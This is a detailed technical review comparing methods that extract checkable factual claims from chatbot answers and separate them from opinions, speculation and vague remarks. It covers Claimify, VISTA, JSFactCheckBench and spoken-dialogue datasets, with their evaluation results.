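4. Decomposition: the model splits the sentence into short claims that make sense on their own. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see which words the chatbot did not write.

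In each of the selection and disambiguation stages, the model answers three times, and a sentence moves on if at least two answers allow it. A sentence that passes every stage takes seven model outputs, while VeriScore needs one. Metropolitansky and Larson leave open whether a different number of attempts would work better. Ni and colleagues had found that asking GPT-4 the same question many times was a poor way to identify reliable labels.

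One answer in the test data described an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. At the selection stage, the model classified "mind blowing" as subjective and the figure as checkable, so it removed the phrase and kept the figure. The disambiguation stage must then identify the explosion, because "the explosion" is a vague search term. If an earlier sentence mentions a supernova, the model can insert that word. A fact-checker can then compare the figure with an astronomy reference.

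The table shows what the selection stage did with this sentence and five others.

| Subject of the sentence | What Claimify kept | What it cut, and why |
|---|---|---|
| A spinning neutron star | Speeds up to 600 rotations per second | "Mind blowing", as subjective |
| Threatened organisms | Logging, mining, grazing and climate change threaten some of them | They may not survive much longer, as speculation |
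| Islamic calligraphy | It developed various styles over time and across regions | It reflects a civilisation's creativity, as interpretation |
| Regenerative medicine | Nothing | It could revolutionise transplantation, as speculation |
| Getting around at a destination | Nothing | Use public transport, as advice |
| Archaeology in this century | Nothing | Many discoveries have changed our understanding, as a general introduction |

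The model dropped the sentence about regenerative medicine because "could" signals a possible outcome instead of a present fact. Speculation stays if the sentence attributes it to someone. In one example from the selection prompt, some economists expect a regulation to double production costs immediately, while others predict a gradual rise. The prompt leaves this sentence unchanged because a checker can find out what economists predicted without knowing whether they were right.

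Claimify's prompts are less consistent about evaluative words. An example in the selection prompt shortens a man's "pivotal role" in a project to a "role". But an example answer in the decomposition prompt includes the claim that John Smith's guidance has been "pivotal" in the growth of successful startups. Records might show that Smith advised a startup, but they would seldom show how much his advice mattered. The prompts also have no rule for statements of feeling such as "I love the west of Ireland", so the model must rely on the general instruction to keep only specific and verifiable statements.

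### Sentences with two meanings

Claimify checks for two kinds of ambiguity. In what Metropolitansky and Larson call referential ambiguity, a reader can't tell what a word or phrase refers to, such as "they", "the policy" and "next year" in "They will update the policy next year". Structural ambiguity comes from grammar. A sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that each company did both or that each did one. The model has to judge whether readers who saw the question and the context would probably agree on one reading.

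Structural ambiguity can make it hard to tell fact from opinion. In one answer, Copilot began a sentence with "According to CNN", praised solar power as a solution to the climate crisis and ended with a forecast that it could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years. The forecast could be CNN's, in which case a fact-checker can look for the report, or it could be Copilot's own speculation. Claimify could not determine which, so it discarded the sentence.

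This caution loses checkable claims, because Claimify discards a whole ambiguous sentence even when part of it is clear. One list item mentions the announcement of a winning project "by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project, but on both readings the announcement took place on that date. Claimify would never check the date, even if it were wrong. Keeping what all the readings share would save such claims.

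Metropolitansky and Larson excluded 590 of their 6,490 sentences from the comparison with other methods, either because Claimify had found them ambiguous or because they were unusable, such as questions and incomplete statements. Unusable sentences made up about 8% of the total, so ambiguity alone removed roughly 1%. The real loss from ambiguity may be larger, since some list items, possibly including the one about Taniguchi, could belong to both groups. Because these sentences were excluded, losing them does not lower Claimify's scores.

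### What the annotators counted as a claim

To test Claimify, three people labelled all 6,490 sentences in 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They practised on 18 answers in two rounds, and then two of them independently labelled each remaining answer. The discussions after each practice round probably explain much of the rise in their agreement (alpha) from 0.44 to 0.72, so another team that only read the written guidelines might start closer to 0.44.

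The guidelines define a factual claim much as Ni and colleagues do, and a sentence needs only one to count. Annotators had to ignore whether the sentence was relevant to the question and whether it cited a source. Several kinds of sentence do not count:

- Advice, such as a suggestion to show appreciation to your friends.
- Generic statements, such as one calling basketball a fun game that matters to many people.
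- Speculation, such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare".
- Interpretation, such as the remark that something implies John Smith is courageous.
- Statements that the chatbot found nothing or cannot answer.

Sentences that only introduce a list or sum up what came before usually don't count either. One example in the guidelines is a statement that climate change has had several significant economic effects, followed by a list of them. The items in the list are the claims to check, and checking the introduction too would add little. But on its own, the introduction looks like a claim that economists could confirm. Its label depends on the sentences around it, so a program that sees one sentence at a time can't apply the rule.

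### Errors per thousand sentences

The annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the 5,900 sentences that remained in the comparison. At that rate, 630 of every 1,000 sentences would contain a claim and 370 would not. Claimify had a recall of 93.9%, so it would miss 6.1% of the 630, or about 38. Its specificity was 88.3%, so it would wrongly keep 11.7% of the 370, or about 43. The next table gives the same estimates for the other methods that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, including DnD, a 2024 method by Wanner and colleagues that splits and rewrites sentences with a single prompt.

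| Method | Sentences with a claim that it missed, out of 630 | Sentences without a claim that it kept, out of 370 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 38 | 43 |
| AFaCTA | 35 | 149 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 25 | 161 |
| VeriScore | 203 | 8 |
| SAFE | 3 | 346 |
| DnD | 3 | 360 |

VeriScore would waste very few searches, but it would leave more than five times as many claim-bearing sentences unchecked as Claimify. Some of these apparent misses may reflect different definitions, because VeriScore looks for specific events and states, while the annotators also accepted vaguer facts, such as the claim that Jane Doe's approach includes embracing adaptability.

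AFaCTA and Factcheck-Bench missed slightly fewer claims than Claimify but kept three to four times as many sentences that contained no claim. Missing context may be part of the reason. In this test, AFaCTA received one sentence on either side of the sentence being classified and the Factcheck-Bench classifier received none, which makes it hard to recognise a sentence that introduces a list.

DnD extracted something from nearly every sentence. One of the methods in the study turned a pleasantry into two claims, that the user's question was interesting and that it was important. Across all the answers, DnD produced 29,036 claims, SAFE 24,185, Claimify 12,533 and VeriScore 7,475. A fact-checker that searched for evidence on each claim would do more than twice as much work with DnD as with Claimify.

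SAFE's figure of 346 sentences probably reflects a version without the relevance filter that Wei and colleagues designed to remove unwanted claims. Metropolitansky and Larson mention only two prompts, one that splits a sentence and another that makes the pieces self-contained. The filter would probably have changed little. It removed only 11% of claims in a small test by Song and colleagues, and SAFE extracted nearly four claims from the average sentence here, so few sentences would have lost all of theirs.

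### Looking inside the sentence

Counting the sentences in which a method finds a claim can't show whether it kept the factual part of a mixed sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One method might extract the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another extracts the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both get the same sentence-level score because each found a claim, although the first kept the opinion and lost both numbers.

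Element-level coverage measures this difference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, breaks each sentence into elements of information, marks each element as checkable or not, and judges whether the extracted claims cover it. The flag sentence has two checkable elements, the numbers, and one uncheckable element, "iconic". The first method gets all three wrong because it omits both numbers and includes the opinion, while the second method gets all three right.

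| Method | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements left out or only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |

Claimify lost about one checkable element in eight, twice the rate at which it missed whole sentences. It must therefore lose some facts from sentences it keeps, either because the selection stage cuts too much or because a later stage leaves something out. SAFE extracted claims from nearly every sentence but covered almost exactly the same share of the facts. It also included about three-quarters of the uncheckable material, most of which Claimify removed.

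These percentages leave out many hard cases, because Metropolitansky and Larson used only the 81% of sentences on which GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed about whether there was anything to check. GPT-4o's judgements on those sentences seem sound. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed a sample of 80, accepted the elements for 76, and disagreed with 3% of the coverage labels.

Cutting and rewriting could also change a sentence's meaning, but this seldom happened. GPT-4o classified 99% of Claimify's claims as following from the original sentence and its context. The share was about the same for VeriScore, 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for DnD.

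A claim can follow from its source and still mislead a fact-checker. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a program might judge it false after finding that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. To test for this problem, they compared each claim with a version that included all the available context, and checked both against search results. The shorter claim passed this test in about 81% of cases for Claimify, compared with 78% or 79% for the others. Claimify's lead is small, and the results suggest that lost context remains a problem for all four methods.

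### How much the comparison proves

Claimify's lead is probably somewhat overstated, because its instructions closely match the annotators' guidelines. All six examples of sentences without a claim in its selection prompt also appear in the guidelines, one of them slightly reworded, and all six of the guidelines' examples of mixed sentences appear in the prompt. Claimify therefore used the annotators' own definition, while the other methods used their original instructions with small edits. The comparison shows that GPT-4o can apply a detailed definition well. Showing that the separate stages also help would require giving the other methods the same examples.

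The annotator who settled the disagreements was also an author, though the other two annotators had no part in creating Claimify. All the sentences came from a single set of answers that Copilot based on web searches, so they contained more facts than casual conversation would. Every method ran on the same model, GPT-4o.

Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues (2025), in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, applied Claimify's process to social media posts for a contest. They used Grok 3 to extract the main claim from each post, then had it criticise and revise its answer once. The contest scored claims with METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference claim. The method scored 0.33 and came 12th of 17. A much smaller model that the team had trained on the contest's data scored 0.37, while copying the first 100 characters of each post scored 0.23.

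Even so, Wilder and colleagues read a few of the results and judged claims from the revised Claimify process to be among the most useful. One sarcastic post gave a US senator's salary and said of a house, "This is Joe Biden's house... seems legit". The better outputs also spelled out the insinuation that the house looked too expensive for that salary. This adds little to the METEOR score, because the reference claim left out both the salary and the question of affordability. The contest also requires a claim for every post, so it can't test whether Claimify identifies posts with nothing to check.

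### Different rules in 2026

Later fact-checking pipelines have borrowed from Claimify but differ on what to keep. The step in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* for facts buried in generic language closely resembles one in Claimify's decomposition prompt. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* criticizes multi-stage pipelines for their cost and delay, and puts a similar sequence into a single model call. The model keeps the checkable part of a sentence, makes it self-contained and splits it into claims. If it finds nothing to check or can't resolve an ambiguity, it returns a fixed phrase. Before splitting, the model also notes how the parts of the sentence are related, for instance as cause and effect, which should help with sentences like the one about Chuck Norris's karate victory.

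The researchers trained a small Llama model on this task, rewarding it for claims that led to correct verdicts and that another model rated highly. The final verdicts had an average macro F1 of 71.75% across six test settings, compared with 69.76% when the same small model used VeriScore's prompt. Without this training, the model scored about 69.2% with the new four-step prompt, so the longer instructions alone didn't help, at least on a small model. These scores measure the accuracy of the verdicts, not how well the model separated facts from opinions.

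Other pipelines are designed to keep too much rather than too little. *To Call or Not to Call*, which studies when language models benefit from tools such as web search, uses an extraction prompt that favours recall. The study compares the scores of answers written with and without a search. If both answers contain a similar share of opinions, keeping those opinions lowers both scores but affects the difference between them much less. Keeping opinions would do more harm in a tool that shows warnings to users.

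HallDetect forbids the kind of rewriting that Claimify depends on. The system, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, checks whether a summary or an answer agrees with a given document. Its extraction prompt instructs the model to copy claims exactly as written, even if they seem wrong, and not to fix, rephrase or interpret them. Otherwise, the model might change "Cork is the capital of Ireland" to "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" while extracting the claim, and the check would miss the error.

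Copying has drawbacks for mixed sentences. The prompt asks for factual claims but has no rule about opinions, and a model that copies the sentence about the Cliffs of Moher exactly will also copy the opinion that the view is breathtaking. Copying also keeps pronouns, which Oukelmoun and colleagues name as the pipeline's main weak point because a claim about "he" can seem to contradict the document.

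HallDetect's scoring makes a stray opinion expensive. For each claim, an inference model finds the passage that supports it most strongly and the passage that contradicts it most strongly. The claim's score is the first probability minus the second. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole response. Otherwise it combines the scores as follows:

Hallucination score = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

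A result of 0.5 or more also counts as a hallucination. Suppose a response makes two well-supported claims, each scoring 0.9, and adds an opinion that the document neither supports nor contradicts, scoring 0.02. The product is 0.0162, its cube root is about 0.25, and the hallucination score is about 0.75. The system would flag the response even though both facts are right. In tests on news summaries, HallDetect caught at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider a missed error worse.

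Some instructions accept evaluative words that have a measurable basis. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train language models to attach a confidence level to each claim they write. During training, another model judges whether each claim is verifiable, using a prompt from FactBench, an earlier benchmark. The prompt excludes personal judgements but accepts terms such as "more viable" if they imply a measurable tendency. It therefore accepts the claim that gold could become more viable for consumer electronics if its price dropped. Claimify's instructions would probably exclude that claim as speculation.

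The FactBench rule has some merit. "Galway is a better base than Dublin for seeing the cliffs" contains a judgement, but distances and bus timetables are relevant to it. The difficulty is deciding which judgements to accept. The same prompt rejects a claim that obese people without metabolic problems can be healthy, because the sentence gives no measurable definition of "healthy". Yet doctors do have measures of health, and the sentence about gold doesn't define "viable" either. The prompt also accepts any forecast that states its condition, because a reader can judge whether it is logically plausible. But a plausible forecast can still turn out wrong, and a search for evidence may not settle it.

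Liu and Wang use the verdicts to train the model. The final stage of training penalizes a response unless its share of verifiable claims exceeds 0.7. This should teach the model to write fewer opinions and vague statements, so the prompt's definition of "verifiable" affects both the text and the later checking.

"Verifiable" has another meaning in *DEER*, a benchmark by Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) for software that searches the web and writes long research reports. *DEER* sorts claims into six types by where their evidence can be found in the report, and checks only the first three. The examples in the table come from a passage about solar panels.

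| Type of claim | Example | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| A: cites a source | Some solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories | Yes |
| B: relies on a source cited in the same paragraph | Layers of different materials explain the increase | Yes |
| C: relies on a source cited in an earlier paragraph | Solar farms will need less land | Yes |
| D to F: structural, internal or without a source | The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | No |

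The hurricane claim would be clearly checkable under the definition Claimify's annotators used, since engineers test panels against wind. DEER treats it as non-verifiable because the report offers no source for it. The claim about land is a forecast, but DEER still checks it because an earlier citation might support it. These rules suit a benchmark that measures how well reports use their sources, but they don't separate facts from opinions.

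Han and colleagues compared the automatic labels with those of experts. The model they adopted, GPT-5-mini, reached an F1 of 79.0 on the two-way choice between claims to check and claims to skip, and 67.5 on all six types. GPT-5.2, a larger model that cost about three times as much to run at the same setting, reached 80.8 on the two-way choice. This small gain suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the categories themselves, since even experts must use judgement to decide whether an earlier citation covers a later sentence. Claimify's F1 of 93.5 is not comparable with these scores because it measures a different distinction on different texts.

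## Recording why a claim cannot be checked, 2025 to 2026

Claimify and VeriScore discard whatever they can't check without recording why, so their output doesn't show whether a missing sentence contained a feeling, a vague comparison or an admission that the chatbot didn't know. The reason affects what to do next. A factual claim without evidence may need a longer search, and a vague one may need a figure, but a feeling needs no checking. Two projects from 2025 and 2026, VISTA and JSFactCheckBench, therefore use labels that give a reason.

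### Honest opinions that counted as hallucinations

When a language model makes something up, researchers call it a hallucination. Dialogue benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 used a broader test based on whether a given source supported the reply. Lewis and colleagues describe three of them. BEGIN contains replies that early language models wrote in the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, with human ratings of how well the source supports each one. FaithDial marks where the human wizards' replies stray from the Wikipedia text and supplies corrected versions. AIS ("attribution to identified sources") tests whether a reply's content comes from a given document. All three essentially treat anything the document can't verify as a hallucination, whether it is an invented date or a sincere opinion.

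*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) applied the definitions from BEGIN and AIS to three collections of human conversations used to train chatbots. A reply counted as a hallucination if the text given to the speaker did not fully confirm it, even if the reply was true. This explicitly included personal opinions, experiences and feelings. Under this definition, the wizard who had seen armadillos at the zoo and then explained their Spanish name would have produced a "partial hallucination", because Wikipedia covers only the name.

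Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each collection. They also noted what the speaker was doing, such as giving advice, asking a question or making a "disclosure", which means revealing their own opinion, experience, thought or feeling.

| Training conversations | Replies with full or partial hallucinations | Share of hallucinations that were disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 50.9% |
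| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 56.2% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 61.5% |

The definition makes sense for a museum guide that should stick to the catalogue. But someone who reads that 62% of replies contained hallucinations might conclude that most speakers got their facts wrong, when about half of the hallucinations were statements people made about themselves.

Training a chatbot to avoid personal remarks can also make its replies less relevant to the conversation. Dziri and colleagues tested CTRL, a version of GPT-2 that its developers had steered towards objective statements that the source supports. On the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, 36.0% of its replies contained hallucinations, compared with 81.2% for ordinary GPT-2. However, another 42.0% of CTRL's replies agreed with the source but didn't fit the conversation, often because CTRL had copied large chunks of the source text. Only 8.5% of the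 human wizards' replies had this fault.

### Four reasons instead of one

Lewis and colleagues designed VISTA to separate opinions from unsupported facts. It checks each turn of a chatbot's conversation against a document that comes with the turn, such as a Wikipedia passage, and doesn't search the web. A language model carries out four steps:

1. Extraction: the model reads the conversation so far and lists every claim in the latest turn, including opinions and claims that the turn only implies.
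2. Verification: it compares each claim with the document and with a store of claims from earlier turns. If these sources directly support the claim, the model marks it "verified", and otherwise "unverifiable".
3. Categorisation: for each unverifiable claim, it chooses one of four reasons.
4. Storage: it adds the verified claims and the opinions to the store and leaves out the rest.

The table gives the four reasons, with examples from VISTA's prompts.

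| Reason | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Opinions, recommendations, personal experiences and conversational remarks | The speaker's favourite painter is Claude Monet |
| Contradicted | Claims that conflict with the document | A science park is indoors, although the document describes outdoor activities |
| Lacking evidence | Factual claims that the document doesn't settle | The Cleveland Guardians are the only baseball team in Ohio |
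| Abstention | Refusals and admissions of not knowing | The speaker doesn't know how many dog breeds there are |

The label "lacking evidence" refers only to the document at hand. The claim about Ohio is false, because Cincinnati also has a baseball team, but the document in the example mentions only Cleveland. A pipeline with web access could search further when a claim receives this label.

VISTA gives a reason only after a claim has failed verification, whereas Claimify removes opinions before verification. In VISTA, an opinion therefore takes two model calls, one to try to verify it and one to explain the failure. VISTA can also mark an opinion as "verified" if the document happens to express the same view.

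One example in the prompts is the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern. The sample answer labels it out of scope because it concerns personal preferences. That label is doubtful, since the claim describes other people's preferences rather than expressing one, and a survey could find out which machines most people prefer and why. "Lacking evidence" would fit better. A model that learns from this example may let invented statistics about public taste pass as opinions.

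### Facts that a sentence takes for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without stating it. The sentence "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" reports the speaker's ignorance and presupposes that embroidery is such a technique, as would the same sentence with "I knew." VISTA's instructions require the model to list the fact and the speaker's ignorance of it as separate claims.

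This rule can identify factual claims in sentences that seem purely personal. In another of VISTA's examples, a user has asked for Pixar films and the chatbot offers its "personal favorite", *Finding Nemo*. The sample answer separates the preference, which no document can confirm, from the claim that *Finding Nemo* is a Pixar film. Errors in such presuppositions can do harm. Suppose the Cliffs of Moher are open, but a chatbot tells someone planning a week in Ireland, "I was so sorry to hear that the Cliffs of Moher have closed." A filter that looks for feelings would exclude the sentence from fact-checking, and the user might cancel the trip.

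AFaCTA ignores facts that a sentence only assumes, which avoids many trivial claims. VISTA's rule includes these facts, so it produces some. For example, its sample answer turns a greeting to a museum visitor called Marie into the claims that her name is Marie and that both speakers are at the museum. The extra work seems worthwhile for a chatbot, because users may act on a false assumption as readily as on a false statement.

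Presuppositions also explain why VISTA extracts claims from a whole turn. Lewis and colleagues found that the model missed more of the implied content when they first split the turn into sentences. They also removed this step from FActScore, which they used for comparison, because FActScore's accuracy on AIS was about 11% lower with it when DeepSeek-V3 did the checking.

### Why VISTA stores opinions

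A chatbot might say it loves Galway and, ten turns later, that it has never liked the place. No document can show which statement is sincere, but the two conflict, and a user who notices will trust the chatbot less. VISTA stores opinions to catch such reversals. It stores verified facts so that they can support later claims. In one FaithDial conversation, a speaker compares Elvis Presley, the king of rock and roll, with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The document for that turn covers only Jackson, but VISTA could verify the claim about Elvis using an earlier turn.

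Lewis and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations from another dataset, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier one. The table shows the share of contradictions that three models found.

| Model | Standard VISTA | With the full conversation added | With the conversation but without stored claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 61% | 34% |

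The stored claims were a poor substitute for the conversation. For example, one chatbot said that its brother lived out of town and later that he lived in the city, but as separate claims, they could describe different brothers. VISTA's instructions may add to the problem because they require a single reason for each claim and their definition of "contradicted" mentions only the document, so a reversed opinion fits "out of scope" just as well as "contradicted".

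When the models could read the whole conversation, the store of claims still helped DeepSeek-V3 a lot but barely helped GPT-5. These conversations came without documents, so most of the stored claims were probably opinions and personal details. The result suggests that storing them helps weaker models. Just asking GPT-5 to judge the reply in context worked slightly better than using it with the improved VISTA, with an F1 of 89.1% compared with 86.1%.

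Storing opinions is also risky, because the verification step uses the stored statements as evidence. If a chatbot invents a visit to Galway and mentions it again later, VISTA could mark the second mention as verified. The label would correctly show that the chatbot had been consistent, but a user would probably read it as confirmation that the visit took place.

### How well people and models used the labels

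To test the labels, three linguistics students annotated 140 conversations from four dialogue benchmarks, BEGIN, FaithDial, AIS and FADE. DeepSeek-V3 drafted a list of claims for each turn, and the students could add, edit or delete claims before labelling them. Of the final 888 claims, 418 were verified, 227 were out of scope, 213 lacked evidence, 22 were abstentions and 8 were contradicted. Lewis and colleagues deliberately included some conversations that were likely to contain abstentions or contradictions, so these counts don't show how common each label is in ordinary chat.

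Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.832, much higher than the 0.49 that Gupta and colleagues found when DialFact workers judged whether a reply was checkable. Judging one short claim is probably easier than judging a whole reply, and the students had an hour of live training. But the figure covers only claims that matched across annotators, so it leaves out disagreements about which claims a turn contained. The students' lists of claims overlapped by about 75% on average.

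The students' labels also exposed inconsistencies in the older benchmarks, differing from the original labels on 60 of the 227 turns. In 52 of these, the original annotators had accepted a turn that the students found unverifiable. Of those 52 turns, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted facts, and the other 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements. The annotators were meant to reject anything that the document didn't support, but they sometimes accepted opinions. They had no label for opinions, so they had to mark them as either supported or hallucinated, and neither label describes an opinion well.

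GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones, chose the same label as the students for 81.5% of the claims. Its macro F1 was 69.1%. Readers can calculate the F1 for each label from the published counts.

| Label | Claims with this label | Found by GPT-5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 418 | 385 | 89% |
| Out of scope | 227 | 175 | 82% |
| Abstention | 22 | 18 | 71% |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 140 | 70% |
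| Contradicted | 8 | 6 | 33% |

The macro F1 is low mainly because it gives the eight contradicted claims as much weight as the 418 verified ones. GPT-5 identified opinions fairly well. Its most common error, made 41 times, was marking a claim as verified when the document didn't support it. It labelled 20 unsupported factual claims as opinions and made the reverse error 22 times.

Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, found 175 of the 227 opinions, as many as GPT-5 did. But it also labeled 105 of the 213 unsupported factual claims out of scope. Only 55% of the claims it gave this label were actually out of scope, compared with 88% for GPT-5. If a fact-checker skipped every claim with this label, a model like Mistral-7B would leave about half of the unsupported factual claims unchecked. Recall on opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use the label safely.

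In a separate test of abstentions, VISTA correctly sorted 90.6% of 500 chatbot responses, half of which should have counted as refusals or admissions of ignorance. In 7 of the 19 abstentions it missed, the extraction step had left the refusal off the list of claims. For example, it extracted nine claims about privacy and company policy from the reply to a request for strangers' passwords, but did not record that the chatbot had refused.

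VISTA generally beat FActScore in the main comparison with other methods, for example by 79.5% to 67.0% on FaithDial with GPT-5, but this comparison doesn't test the opinion label. To match the older benchmarks, Lewis and colleagues counted a turn as unverifiable if any claim in it had a label other than "verified". This groups opinions with errors again, so a version of VISTA that called every opinion "lacking evidence" would have had the same scores. The evidence that a model can tell opinions from other unverified claims therefore comes from the 888 claims that the students labelled.

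### Opinions under "not enough information"

Splitting a reply into claims doesn't by itself separate opinions from unsupported factual claims. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FineDialFact*, had language models write replies in existing conversations, mixed these with the original human replies and split them all into short claims. People then labelled 1,000 of the claims as supported, refuted or "not enough information". When Chen and colleagues tested language models on this task, they told the models to choose "not enough information" both for factual claims that the evidence didn't settle and for anything that isn't a factual claim, such as an opinion or a question.

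The annotators gave this label to 522 of the 1,000 claims. The number of opinions among them is unknown, but VISTA's counts suggest how many such a category can contain. If Lewis and colleagues had merged their out-of-scope, unsupported and abstaining claims, the combined label would have covered 462 of 888 claims (52%, the same share as in FineDialFact), and nearly half of those 462 would have been opinions. The two projects used different conversations, so the matching shares may be a coincidence.

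The category can also include fragments from the splitting step. The splitting prompt tells the model to copy incomplete sentences unchanged. One reply about the BBC's regional channels produced 13 "facts", eight of which were just channel names, such as "BBC One Wales". A name on its own makes no claim, so no evidence can support or refute it.

Three labels are simpler to apply and are enough for someone who only wants to know which facts have support. They are less useful to researchers who want to improve a system, because "not enough information" doesn't show whether the search failed or the chatbot made no checkable claim.

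### Claims that only look checkable

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* introduced JSFactCheckBench in October 2026, with a separate label for claims that evidence can't settle. Its 85 questions, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, concern misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. Eleven language models supplied 170 answers. A small Llama model then split the answers into claims, filled in missing context, and finally checked and revised each claim so that evidence could objectively verify it.

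Three professional annotators nevertheless agreed that 175 of the 1,913 resulting claims were "unevaluable". The true number is probably higher, because a claim got that label only when all three chose it. If two annotators called a claim unevaluable and the third found a page that supported it, the final label was "supported".

The annotators used "not enough information" only for claims that assert a fact. One example in their guidelines is the claim that someone called Ohtani was born at 21:03 on a certain date. The claim is clear, but the pages the annotators received might not give the time of birth. An unevaluable claim also has the form of an assertion, but no page could confirm or refute it. The guidelines list four subtypes of unevaluable claims.

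| Subtype | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative evaluation | Words such as "many" or "sufficient" without a standard | Japan spends a large amount on scholarships for foreign students |
| Hypothetical conditional | A prospect that depends on an event the claim doesn't assert | If the incident really happened, the truth will come out |
| Statement about the speaker's role | The speaker's own position, abilities or willingness to answer | I can't give details about specific people |
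| Value judgement | What people should do, or what is desirable or important | The government should be more transparent |

The scholarship example shows how adding a figure can make a claim checkable. If the claim gives a budget of 22.2 billion yen, a fact-checker can compare that figure with government records. The records won't show whether the sum is large, but readers can decide that once they know the figure. For claims of this subtype, a fact-checking tool could therefore look up the figure and show it without giving a verdict.

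The rule for conditionals is stricter than the one in the FactBench prompt, which accepts them. The stricter rule seems safer for a tool that must find evidence.

Unevaluable claims seldom answered the question. The annotators also rated each claim's importance, and unevaluable claims made up 5% of direct answers, 9% of supplementary details and 24% of irrelevant remarks. Much of this material was probably padding, so users would lose little if a fact-checker skipped it.

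None of the four subtypes obviously covers a feeling or a personal experience. This gap may not matter for answers to factual questions, but it would in casual conversation. The next table shows how each set of rules should apply to four remarks about Ireland if the source text mentions none of them.

| Remark | Dziri and colleagues | FineDialFact | VISTA | JSFactCheckBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
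| I love the west of Ireland | Hallucination | Not enough information | Out of scope | Unevaluable, but no subtype fits |
| The pub by the harbour opened in 1911 | Hallucination | Not enough information | Lacking evidence | Not enough information |
| Galway gets a lot of rain | Hallucination | Not enough information | Lacking evidence | Unevaluable, for lack of a standard |
| I don't know when the bus leaves | Generic remark | Not enough information | Abstention | Unevaluable, as a statement about the speaker |

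VISTA and JSFactCheckBench treat the claim about "a lot of rain" differently because VISTA has no label for vagueness. A checker that followed VISTA might keep searching for evidence, although what the claim lacks is a standard for what counts as "a lot".

The model tests on JSFactCheckBench, like the main comparison for VISTA, do not cover the new label. The researchers removed all 175 unevaluable claims before testing six language models on the other 1,738, and the models could choose only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The benchmark shows that people can agree on a sizeable set of unevaluable claims, but it does not yet show whether a model can find them.

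### Spoken conversations

Checkable claims are harder to separate from opinions and feelings in podcasts and voice messages, because speakers interrupt, hedge and refer back to earlier remarks. Three collections of spoken dialogue from 2025 and 2026 label parts as check-worthy or not, but don't record why a part is not check-worthy. They also define check-worthiness very differently.

In *MAD*, Chun, Terrisse and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 600 short conversations, each about a political claim that human fact-checkers had already judged true or false. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) followed with a larger collection, MAD2, in *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues*. Chun and colleagues' TRILOGUE, a collection in English, Russian and Kazakh, starts from news articles.

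| Collection | What counts as worth checking | Share marked |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | A sentence that refers to, questions or elaborates on the original claim | 1,748 of 4,915 sentences (36%) |
| MAD2 | A verifiable factual assertion that matters to public debate and could cause harm if false | 1,230 of 8,192 sentences (15%) |
| TRILOGUE | No definition in the labelling prompts | 112,160 of 187,544 turns (60%) |

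MAD's rule depends on a sentence's topic, not on whether evidence could settle it. In one conversation, a father says that officials calculated an unemployment rate over just two days of Thanksgiving week. The other speaker replies that they don't measure it for only two days, and this sentence is marked as worth checking because it concerns the original claim. The speaker adds that the statistics bureau has used one method for decades. That sentence isn't marked, although public records could settle it. A program trained on these labels would learn to spot the subject of the conversation and might ignore new factual claims.

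The true-or-false labels in MAD and MAD2 are also a problem, because every check-worthy sentence takes its label from the claim that inspired the conversation. The father's claim is false, so the reply that correctly denies it is also labelled false. A model that does well on these labels has learned to recognise conversations about false claims rather than to judge what each speaker says.

MAD2's definition is closer to what a fact-checker needs, but it requires a claim to be both checkable and important, so it would leave out a claim that gives the wrong bus time. The stricter definition probably explains much of the drop from 36% to 15%, but the conversations in MAD2 are also new, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

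Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every turn in TRILOGUE as check-worthy or not, using prompts that don't define "check-worthy". It marked 70% of the English turns as check-worthy, but only 56% of the Russian and 53% of the Kazakh ones. The conversations themselves may differ, or the model may apply the term differently in each language. A second language model agreed with 93.7% of the labels across the whole collection, which shows that the two models apply the term similarly but not what criteria they use.

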